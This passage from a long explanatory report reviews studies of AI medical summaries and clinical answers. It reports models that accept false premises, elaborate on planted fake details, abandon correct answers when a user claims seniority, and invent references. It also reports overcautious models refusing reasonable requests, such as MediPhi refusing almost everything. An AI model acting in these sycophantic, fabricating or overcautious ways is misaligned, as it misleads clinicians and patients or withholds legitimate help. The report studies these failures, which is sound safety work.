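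Williams and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from June 2023, so their study is now mainly of historical interest. They sampled 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. The notes had a median of about 800 words, which GPT-4 cut to 235. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed each summary. They found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%, while 33% had no errors. Most errors were minor. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, the mean score was 0.57.

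Kahl and colleagues collected physicians' opinions of the San Diego tool and did not check every claim in its summaries. Ten physicians tried the tool on recent patients' records in August and September 2024 and commented on 147 summaries. They made 71 positive remarks, 46 about missing information, 20 about confusing information and 5 about hallucinations. The physicians reported only what they happened to notice, so the tool's hallucination rate cannot be calculated from these counts. Some information was missing because the token limit kept many notes out of the tool's input, but in other cases the tool left out information from a note it had used. One summary omitted that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant.

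The Mount Sinai researchers used software to break 671 summaries into 40,452 units of roughly one claim each and check them for hallucinations. The software flagged 11.79% of the units. That figure depends on the detector's accuracy, although Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as fabricated. The researchers compared the detector's results with physicians' judgments on only five summaries. The two matched on 96.95% of 295 units and differed on nine. That disagreement rate of about 3% is not small compared with a flagged rate of about 12%, and five summaries are too few to show how the detector performs on unusual charts.

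| Study | What the model summarised | Unit counted | Added errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Mock consultations | Sentence | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 | One emergency note | Summary | 42% with hallucinations; 10% with inaccuracies | 47% |
| Kahl and colleagues | Selected notes from a chart | Physicians' remarks | 5 remarks | 46 remarks |
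| Mount Sinai preprint, from Yesil Science | Selected notes from a chart | Single claim | 11.79% flagged by software | No figure |
| Stanford pilot, from TechTarget | A hospital stay | Summary | 2% with hallucinations; 20% with inaccuracies | 25% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the gap between 1.47% and 42% arises because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of whole documents. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a 29-sentence note had none would be 0.9853^29, or about 0.65. About 35% of notes would then contain at least one, which is not far from Williams and colleagues' 42%.

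The assumption of independence is probably wrong. The experiment in which GPT-4 listed facts before writing accounted for 54 of the 191 hallucinations but only 25 of the 450 notes. When errors cluster, fewer notes are affected, so the true share of notes with a hallucination is likely to be somewhat below 35%.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest matches Asgari and colleagues' per-sentence rate, so much of the range may come from differences in units.

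A gap remains even when both results are counted per document. The Mount Sinai summaries had about 60 claims each, so the detector flagged about seven claims per summary, compared with 0.4 hallucinations per note in Asgari and colleagues' data. The task may explain part of the gap, because a mock consultation is one short conversation, whereas a chart contains years of notes that contradict each other. Some of the detector's flags may also be false alarms.

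*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested models on specialised reports of thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. Hallucination rates were 23–25%, and in most of the errors the model gave the wrong side or the wrong vessel.

The choice of model also matters. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same notes and the same prompt, which makes the comparison fairly clean. GPT-3.5 hallucinated in 64% of its summaries and GPT-4 in 42%. Inaccuracies appeared in 36% of GPT-3.5's summaries and 10% of GPT-4's, but omissions barely differed, at 50% and 47%. A better model may therefore reduce false statements more than omissions, although one pair of old models is weak evidence for a general rule.

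The studies also define hallucination differently. Williams and colleagues called a false statement a hallucination only if the correct information was absent from the source note, and an inaccuracy if the summary contradicted correct information in the note. Asgari and colleagues counted both as hallucinations, and 56 of their 191 were negations, in which the generated note denied a clinically relevant fact. By their definition, GPT-4's hallucination rate in the emergency study would have been between 42% and 52%.

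Counting omissions depends even more on definitions, because someone has to decide what a summary should have contained. In the Stanford pilot, the ratings came from physicians as they worked, and they may have been more forgiving or busier than paid reviewers. That and the pilot's newer software could account for some of its low hallucination rate of 2%.

### Compared with clinicians' own summaries

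In one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, notes that clinicians wrote themselves had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* found nearly the opposite for narratives of hospital stays, where the model's drafts were at least as complete as physicians' but contained more confabulations (invented statements).

In a Stony Brook University study of 60 long and complicated hospital stays, reviewers also found fewer missing details in the model's summaries than in those people wrote, and errors in both, according to UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases*. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, reviewers preferred the model's one-line summaries in 50.5% of cases and the physicians' in 38.4%. The physicians' versions occasionally left out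 key details but had more contextual nuance. That nuance would probably include words like "possible", so a preference for the model's version is weak evidence that it handles uncertain diagnoses well.

### Inherited errors remain uncounted

All of these rates measure added errors and omissions. The researchers did not set out to identify which statements in the source were false, so the rates don't measure how often summaries repeat errors from the source.

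Williams and colleagues describe the original emergency note as the "ground-truth", so a copied error counts as correct, as it did in the evaluation of ChatEHR and presumably does for the Mount Sinai detector. A model can even lose marks for dropping an error. If the record still lists a drug that the patient stopped taking years ago and the model leaves it out, a reviewer who thinks the drug relevant may record an omission. The question hardly arises in Asgari and colleagues' study, because the consultations were mock ones and the patient had no real medical history to misremember.

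The San Diego physicians worked with real charts and could in principle have spotted a summary that repeated a chart's mistake. But none of the 11 categories that Kahl and colleagues used for the comments separates mistakes in the chart from mistakes the tool made. To count inherited errors, a researcher has to know what is wrong with the source. One way is to check each chart against independent evidence, as Grattan and colleagues did with copied notes. A quicker way is to plant a known falsehood. *Healthcare AI repeats lies*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study that did this, in which several models accepted a fake recommendation in a real discharge summary.

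## What models do when a note or a question contains a false statement

Suppose the knee patient's surgeon skips the summary and instead asks the software, "This man had a pulmonary embolism in March. How should I manage his blood thinners around the operation?" The surgeon is repeating an error from the emergency note, so the question contains a *false premise*, a false statement that a question takes for granted.

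Suppose a note wrongly says that a patient recently had an embolism. A model can repeat the error, for instance by opening its answer with "Given his recent embolism". It can build on the error by recommending more blood thinner than he needs. Or it can challenge the error, either by citing the scan that found no clot or, if it hasn't received the scan report, by asking whether a scan confirmed the diagnosis. Building on the error is usually worse than repeating it, because a surgeon who reads "recent embolism" may remember that the diagnosis was only a suspicion, but a dose on its own doesn't show him that it was based on that diagnosis.

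### Why models accept what they are given

Models learn to predict the next word from ordinary writing, in which later sentences usually agree with earlier ones. A hospital letter that mentions an embolism in its first line goes on to discuss blood thinners, and rarely contains a later statement that the embolism never happened. A model trained on such text will tend to continue as if the first line were true.

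Hospitals usually want a model to rely on the chart. If a chart gives a very low potassium level, the summary should report that level and not the more typical one found in the model's training text. But a model that relies on the chart will copy a wrong potassium level just as readily.

Developers then tune the model to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of this method, points out that assuming the user is right makes an answer look more helpful. The result is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task. They concluded that it probably comes from how developers train these models rather than from a quirk of one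 product.

According to *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), this tuning mostly changes how a model responds, not what it knows. A model can therefore accept a statement in passing that it would call false if asked directly.

### Invented details in case descriptions

One way to test for this is to plant something that does not exist. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, gave six models 300 short case descriptions, each with one invented detail. A similar example would be a patient with a raised level of an invented blood protein. Any explanation of which diseases raise the protein would have to be made up, so the answers are fairly easy to grade.

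Across 5,400 outputs, the models elaborated on the invented detail 50% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. These answers contain both inherited and added errors. The invented protein comes from the input, but the model adds the list of diseases that raise it, which makes the protein look like established medicine.

When the researchers added a warning to the instructions, the average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. A short warning is about the easiest safeguard to add, so a reduction of a third is worthwhile, but the average model still elaborated on more than four in ten of the invented details.

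In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran the test on the newer GPT-5. Without a warning, it adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a warning, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%, about a third of GPT-4o's. The size of that drop suggests that GPT-5 can usually detect an invented detail but does not do so by default. If so, two hospital tools that run on the same model could behave very differently, depending on instructions that the vendor wrote and the clinicians may never see.

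A warning can also do harm if it makes a model question details that are real. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chart contains 1,000 statements, of which 20 are false, and a warned model flags 18 of the false statements and 5% of the 980 true ones. It would raise 49 false alarms, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong, and a busy surgeon would soon stop reading them. A test in which every case contains a falsehood cannot reveal this problem, because a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

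### False recommendations in discharge notes

The fake recommendation in a discharge summary that Becker's wrote about comes from a much larger test by the same group, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. The journal reported 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to a *Lancet* commentary reprinted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. Mount Sinai's press release for the same paper, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. The release does not explain the difference, and the journal's numbers seem safer to use.

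*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers used three kinds of text:

- Real hospital discharge notes, into each of which two physicians inserted one false recommendation. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.
- 140 health myths that physicians picked from more than 760 posts on two public forums.
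- Simulated cases that two physicians had checked. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) puts their number at 300.

The basic prompt asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, so a model "accepted" a false claim if it failed to flag it. The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports rates for two of the three kinds of text: 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the forum posts.

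Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, told the press that the models respond more to the wording of a claim than to its accuracy. That may be true, but comparing the notes with the forum posts is weak evidence for it, because they differed in their false claims as well as their style. The forum posts contained popular myths, such as the use of garlic as a rectal remedy, and the models' training text probably included many of these myths alongside rebuttals. The notes' advice to drink cold milk for a sore oesophagus is milder and sounds like something a nurse might say. The simulated cases also seem to count against Klang's explanation, because physicians wrote them, presumably in something like clinical language, but the models accepted few of the false claims in them. A better test would put the same false sentence into both a discharge note and a forum post.

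The evidence is better on the wording around each claim, because the researchers varied it. They presented every case again with ten kinds of fallacious argument attached. When the added argument was that many people support the statement, acceptance fell from about a third to about an eighth. This is odd, since the argument was in favour of the statement. One possible reason is that writers often use "many people believe" to introduce a myth, so the phrase itself suggests that the statement is false.

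Acceptance rose, however, when the prompt said that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the statement, or when it warned of serious consequences for anyone who ignored it. Both kinds of argument are common in medical records. In the case that Hersh discusses, the plan to give heparin, which nobody had ordered, appeared for four days in notes signed by more senior doctors. If a senior signature affects a model in the same way as a senior endorsement in a prompt, a copied error could become harder to detect each time a senior doctor signs it. This is only a guess, because nobody seems to have tested the effect of signatures.

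Image-reading models show a similar weakness. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reviews EchoBench, a test in which a confident user pressed models to confirm a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best commercial system, abandoned a correct answer in 45.98% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 59.15%. The pressure was most effective when the user claimed to be a senior physician.

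The 20 models varied widely in how often they accepted false claims. Most of those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) accepted over 45% of the claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, and Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model, accepted more than 60%. The medical model MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, so a hospital can't assume that a product is safer because its maker calls it a medical model.

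### Questions with a false premise

Clinicians and patients also put false statements into their questions. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, built a test of 4,695 such questions, which 60 Chinese physicians checked. One is based on a real case report about a man with blood in his urine and a history of cancer of the oesophagus. It asks for the tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist, and how it should guide treatment. A good answer would say that the index does not exist and then discuss the man's kidney function, which does matter.

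In other traps, the falsehood comes from an earlier turn in the conversation. In one, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, and the researchers altered the assistant's reply so that it blames stress and advises rest. The user then asks for the best way to rest. The question is sensible given that advice, but the pain could be a heart attack, so the model has to contradict the assistant's previous message to give a safe answer.

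The best model in the test, Claude Sonnet 4, had a hallucination rate of 29.1%, and the worst had 59.0%. In the worked example, the rate is the proportion of criteria that an answer fails, so these figures don't show how often a model accepted a false statement. One of the three criteria for the invented index, "CRHI", was to discuss kidney function. A model could reject the index outright, leave out kidney function and still have a hallucination rate of 33% for that answer.

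#### Requests that the model could recognise as illogical

A model that accepts an invented index might not know that the index is invented. Chen and colleagues designed an experiment that rules out ignorance. They chose 50 drugs with both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen (paracetamol), after earlier work showed that the models could match such names almost perfectly. They asked each model to write a persuasive letter saying that one version had new side effects and that people should take the other. The request makes no sense because both names refer to the same drug.

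GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter every time. The researchers then added to the prompt, first telling the model that it could refuse, and then also telling it to recall how the two names were related before answering.

| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |
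| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 66% without explaining the flaw |

Permission to refuse alone made GPT-4 and GPT-4o turn down more than 60% of the requests. This is good evidence that helpfulness overrides knowledge, because permission adds no medical information. The reminder is less useful in practice because someone has to know in advance which fact the model should recall, and a surgeon who knew that the embolism was doubtful would not need reminding. Chen and colleagues make the same point about scaling the method to other requests.

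The researchers graded each answer on whether the model complied and whether it explained the flaw. A model that refused without explaining, as Llama 3 8B usually did after the additions, avoided writing a false letter but did not correct the user's mistaken belief about the drugs.

Chen and colleagues also trained two of the smaller models on 300 examples of good refusals. Afterwards, GPT-4o mini refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that had not been in the training examples, up from 12. Llama 3 8B refused 99, up from 30. However, GPT-4o mini then complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests and Llama 3 8B with only 12, although Chen and colleagues concluded that the training did not make the models refuse too much. Half of the reasonable requests concerned real drug safety recalls, where refusing is also a safety problem.

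### Questions that leave something out

A patient's message can mislead a model by leaving out an important detail, even if everything in it is true. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of an illness, such as gallstones or a pulmonary embolism, and had to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could ask GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

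The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full description directly, but in only about 69% of conversations when participants described the illness in their own words. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care.

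Missing information partly explains the fall from 95% to 69%. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of what the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant gave the rest later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Other participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards one answer. Small differences in wording could also have large effects. Two people sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, and one received advice to seek emergency care while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

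The further fall, from 69% to below 34.5%, is larger and has a different cause. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third were right. Participants chose among them hardly better than chance. A clinician would probably choose better, so this part of the result is weak evidence about doctors who use such tools. The missing information is more worrying for clinics, because the people who write to them through a patient portal are members of the public much like Bean's participants, although they describe their own symptoms rather than a story they have just read.

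Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied those portal messages at a large US academic hospital. They collected 146,000 conversations, each made up of a patient's message and a clinician's reply, and used nearly all of them for training. They compared drafts with clinicians' replies on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages, a fairly ordinary size for a test.

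The models drafted replies using the patient's message and a summary of the chart. They were reasonably good at some parts of this but weak at asking the patient for more information. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she constantly felt sick. The draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. Her doctor deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant.

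In that case, the model had no false statement to repeat. It based its draft on the only cause given in the chart. A fact-checker comparing the draft with the chart would have found no error in the mention of the reflux drug, and nothing to show that the draft was missing a question it should have included.

In the study, three small models with minimal instructions drafted replies to 300 real messages that paid clinicians had also answered carefully. Only 7% of the content in the drafts matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts covered 26% of what the clinician had written. Much of the mismatch must be harmless, since two good doctors would also write different replies to the same patient. The models also had only about 8 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, which helps to protect patients' privacy. Models of that size accepted false claims most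 often in the discharge-note test.

After Seegmiller and colleagues trained the models on past replies from clinicians, the share of each draft that matched the clinician's reply rose from 7% to 15%, but the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covered fell from 26% to 16%. The trained models wrote shorter drafts, which left less to delete but more to add. That might be a bad trade-off for a patient who has left something out, because a tired clinician can delete a needless sentence more easily than think of a missing question.

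Larger models don't necessarily ask for missing information either. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini made up a diagnosis in 18% of cases when the researchers left out the medical image that the question depended on. The models relied on assumptions based on the patient's demographic group instead of replying that there was no image.

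One remedy is to collect the missing information before a clinician or a drafting tool sees the message. Vanderbilt Health has begun to offer patients an assistant that asks a few follow-up questions and then drafts a fuller message, which they can edit or ignore. Such questions might well have revealed the possible pregnancy. The assistant is less likely to help a patient who is sure of something false, such as the patient who believes a letter that wrongly recorded an old clot on the lung.

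### Planted errors and ordinary ones

None of these rates estimates how often a hospital's summary tool relays the errors in its charts. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of studies like these, classes Omar and colleagues' invented details as unlike real-world conditions because the researchers misled the models on purpose. That seems slightly harsh, since an ambient scribe can mishear a drug's name and write one that does not exist, and patients often mistype things, though most errors in records are of another kind.

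An invented protein and a pair of identical drugs both conflict with general medical knowledge, so a model could recognise the problem without knowing anything about the patient. That knowledge gives a model no reason to doubt the note in Grattan and colleagues' study that said quetiapine was on hold when the patient was still receiving it. The error involving a 61-year-old man with an embolism is also medically plausible. A model could therefore pass every test in this section and still relay both errors.

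Ordinary errors may be easier to catch in another respect, because other parts of the record can contradict them, as with the quetiapine. Probably nothing else in the note contradicts a planted recommendation to drink cold milk. So the published rates could be too high or too low for a working chart, and it is hard to tell which without a test that uses real errors and includes the rest of the record.

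The discharge-note test also differs from hospital use in its instructions, because its prompt asked the model to look for false statements. A hospital typically wants a summary to stick to the record, and a model that repeated the advice about cold milk would be following that instruction. Models that missed nearly half of the false recommendations when asked to look for them would presumably challenge even fewer without that request. However, a summary leaves out most of the chart, so it might omit the milk advice for lack of space. Reuters quotes one of the study's leaders as saying that the models would "believe it and pass it along", but the test measured only whether they accepted the false statements, not whether they repeated them in a summary.

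A summary can faithfully include an error without endorsing it, if it identifies who made the claim and when. For example, "The discharge note advises cold milk" is true even though the advice is bad. The clinician is left to judge the advice, which is reasonable when any doctor would recognise it as odd. Attribution works less well for "the emergency note lists possible pulmonary embolism", because the surgeon would still need to open the scan report to learn that the suspicion was wrong.

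The tests also give every falsehood the same weight, regardless of the harm it could do. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) study orthodontic questions, 45 of which name something that does not exist. They argue that a made-up citation should not count the same as a made-up treatment protocol, because a clinician who acted on them would do very different things. Avoiding citrus before a blood test, another false recommendation in the discharge notes, would inconvenience a patient for a morning, but taking blood thinners for a clot that never existed could cause a serious bleed. According to the commentary in *The Lancet*, the discharge-note study did not look at patients' health or at how far users trusted the answers.

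Most of the models in these studies are now old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and Chen and colleagues' versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024. Even *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, which is very recent, compares DeepSeek-R1 with versions of GPT-4o. Newer models probably have more medical knowledge, but it isn't clear that a lack of knowledge caused the problems in these studies. The models in Bean and colleagues' trial named a relevant condition nearly 95% of the time when given the full description, and Chen and colleagues' models correctly identified the two drugs as the same.

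Better safety training may not help much with honest mistakes either. Modi (2026) tested whether six consumer chatbots would write health disinformation on request. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini were substantially vulnerable. A model can learn to refuse such requests partly because they ask for something harmful. But a good assistant ought to answer the surgeon's question about blood thinners, which is flawed only because he has not read a scan result.

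## Errors that come from the medical literature

Suppose the surgeon does read the scan report, drops the embolism from his question, and asks a literature tool such as OpenEvidence which blood thinner to give a 61-year-old man after a knee replacement. The question contains no error, but the papers behind the answer might. A trial can be badly run, later trials can contradict it, and a journal can *retract* the paper reporting it, or formally withdraw it after publication.

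A flawed paper can affect the answer if the model learned the paper's claim during training. The software may also find the paper when the surgeon asks his question and put it in the model's context window, which is called *retrieval*. If a journal retracts a trial this morning, a search this afternoon could in principle find the notice, but a model that finished training last year cannot have learned of it in training.

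### Claims learned in training

Each passage of training text slightly adjusts a model's parameters, so the model holds no library of papers that someone can later correct. A claim that appears often has more influence than one that appears once. The main claim of a famous paper appears in its abstract, in news reports and in later papers that cite it. If the paper is retracted, the notice is usually one short document, and hardly anyone corrects the texts that repeated the claim. Researchers at NYU Langone reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that even a very small amount of false medical text in the training data can make a model's answers more harmful.

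For *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues collected 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or corrected, or that had drawn serious criticism. They asked GPT-4o mini to rate the quality of each paper's research 30 times, based on its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On a scale from one to four stars, 73% of the papers averaged between three ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

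This was an indirect test, because the prompt did not ask about retractions. For two further papers, the researchers mistakenly submitted the retraction notice instead of the abstract. Those papers averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, which suggests that the model could use a retraction notice if it received one.

Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research. Some of those answers may be right, since a retracted paper's claim can still be true. The answers were more cautious on prominent health topics. For five claims, all ten answers expressed doubt, and three of those claims concerned Covid-19. The surgeon's question about blood thinners is more obscure, so the model was probably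 trained on less text that rebuts any false claims about it.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, and asked about retraction directly. The models had no web access, so they could rely only on their training. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All three missed the same 125 papers. These were some of the most publicised retractions in science, so models presumably recognise retractions of ordinary clinical trials less often.

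When a model did recognise a retraction, any detailed reason it gave was usually wrong. Models wrongly described a paper as retracted in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers about sound papers. Thelwall concludes that users can safely ignore a model's claim that a paper has been retracted, but this seems too dismissive. If 20 papers in 10,000 were retracted, then at the rates in this study the models would correctly flag about three of them and wrongly flag about six sound papers. A flagged trial would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of having been retracted, which is a good reason for the surgeon to spend a minute checking the journal's website.

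### How retrieval loses a retraction

A retrieval-based literature tool searches for papers, ranks them, extracts passages and writes an answer. Suppose one of the trials relevant to the surgeon's question was retracted last month.

In the search step, the software turns the question into a query and runs it against an index of papers. If the company copied its index before the retraction, the trial still looks valid. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* that several research tools rely on static databases that their makers do not regularly synchronise with PubMed, the main public index of medical papers. Even with an up-to-date index, a search can return the trial without the retraction notice, because some journals publish the notice as a separate document with its own identifier. Old copies of the paper may also remain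 in online archives.

The software then ranks the results, typically by how closely their text matches the question and sometimes by journal, date or number of citations. A retraction changes none of these except perhaps the rate of new citations, so the trial can stay at the top of the list. Ranking by study quality is harder. A small, poor trial of the exact drug and operation the surgeon asked about will match the question better than a large, careful trial of something slightly different.

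A developer who used a language model to weed out poor studies would not help the surgeon choose between trials if the model rejected nearly all of them. Thelwall asked the same three models whether published papers contained "clear errors" in their methods. The models reported such errors in 86% to 99% of the papers from the journal *Healthcare* on which they gave a clear verdict. Thelwall manually checked 30 papers from the wider test and found that some of the alleged errors were not errors, some were trivial and only two were plausible.

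Full papers take up a lot of space in the context window, so many tools pass on only the abstract or a few relevant passages. The word "retracted" normally appears in the title or in a banner on the journal's web page. A tool that extracts a paragraph of results can omit both this label and the researchers' account of the trial's weaknesses. Losing the label may be the most wasteful of these losses, because models respond well to it. Thelwall's collection of supposedly sound papers turned out to include three whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text, the models correctly called them retracted in eight of nine answers.

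The model may still drop or weaken the warning when it writes the answer. Labenbacher and colleagues marked an answer as wrong if it called a retracted paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction. This standard is strict but fair, because a surgeon who reads that a trial is controversial may think that experts disagree about its results, when the journal has withdrawn them. A correction that changes only one number, such as a dose, is probably even easier to lose, because the title and conclusion stay the same.

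### Tests of tools that search

Models recognise retractions better when they can look things up, but they are still unreliable. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. The correct answer was the retracted paper, so the important result is whether the chatbot also warned that the paper had been retracted.

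ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 answers and pointed out the retraction in 46 of them. Grok 3 used one in 69 answers and pointed out the retraction in 32. The article's text and table disagree slightly on some of these counts. ChatGPT pointed out the retraction 62% of the time, compared with 12% to 18% for models working from memory. Access to the web probably explains most of the difference, although the papers and questions also differed. None of the chatbots wrongly described any of 20 sound papers as retracted.

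DeepSeek-v3 used a retracted paper only once, but it invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. It typically confirmed that a study with the stated conclusion existed, summarised the findings and made up a title. This may be worse than citing the retracted paper without a warning, because a reader who looks up the real paper will usually see the retraction notice on the journal's page. An invented reference makes the withdrawn conclusion appear to have another source, one with no page where a reader could find a notice.

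Labenbacher and colleagues at the Medical University of Graz tested a wider range of tools in the summer of 2025. They used 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet* and a 2020 trial of hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19. They gave nine free tools five tasks for each paper: write an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, identify whether it had been retracted, and explain why.

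| Tool | Papers with all five tasks correct (of 15) | Papers included in an overview or list without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom of the table are built for researchers to search scientific papers. Their scores of zero may make them look worse than they are, because a tool that always failed one task would score zero even if it did everything else well. The last column is closer to what a clinician would experience, since few people ask a tool whether a particular paper has been retracted. The research tools also did poorly on that measure, but Claude and Perplexity did no better than two of them.

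A low number in that column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a tool gets credit for leaving out a retracted paper even if its search failed to find it. To estimate how often that happens, Labenbacher and colleagues later searched for comparable papers that had not been retracted, and the tools found them in up to 90% of cases. This later test used newer versions of the tools, so the comparison is rough. The tools were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated each question, the verdict on Consensus's answer changed about a quarter of the time.

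#### A tool for clinicians only

Several companies sell answer tools that draw on a restricted set of medical sources instead of the open web. This should keep out blog posts and fake journals, but a trial that a leading journal published and later retracted would have qualified as a good source until its retraction.

Labenbacher and colleagues tested OpenEvidence separately, because it covers only health care and could answer for only some of the 15 papers. They report that it performed well in topic overviews but had low accuracy in identifying retracted articles. This may be because OpenEvidence removes retracted papers from its collection, or ranks them low, without keeping a record that it can show to the user. That would help the surgeon when he asks an open question about blood thinners, but it would serve him badly if he had read the retracted trial himself and asked how to apply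 its results, because the tool could not detect the false premise in his question. Both the result and this explanation need to be tested on more papers.

### The invented eye disease

Peer review and retraction do not protect against errors in a source that has undergone neither. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", a disease they had made up. It supposedly caused sore eyes and pink eyelids in people who spent too long in front of screens.

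The preprints contained many hints that they were fake. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser" and that the text states that the entire paper is made up. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

By April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these replies answered questions that named bixonimania, which makes them less surprising, since the fake papers and posts were almost the only text about it. When Osmanovic Thunström gave chatbots only a list of symptoms,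 they first suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she rejected those and mentioned screens and blue light.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how training data ends up in a model's answers, but the timing suggests that at least some of the answers came from retrieval. The chatbots repeated the claims within about four months, whereas the version of GPT-4o mini that Thelwall and colleagues tested in September 2024 had training text that ended in October 2023. The preprint server has since taken both papers down, so a search should no longer find them there, but their removal would not affect a model that learned about bixonimania in training.

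Other researchers then amplified the error by citing the preprints, and one peer-reviewed article described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made the chatbots rank it more highly, though she does not give measurements. The article certainly made the error harder to spot. Anyone who opened the original preprint could see from its mention of the Starship Enterprise that it was a joke, but the article that cited it had real authors and appeared in a real journal.

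### Summaries that go further than the study

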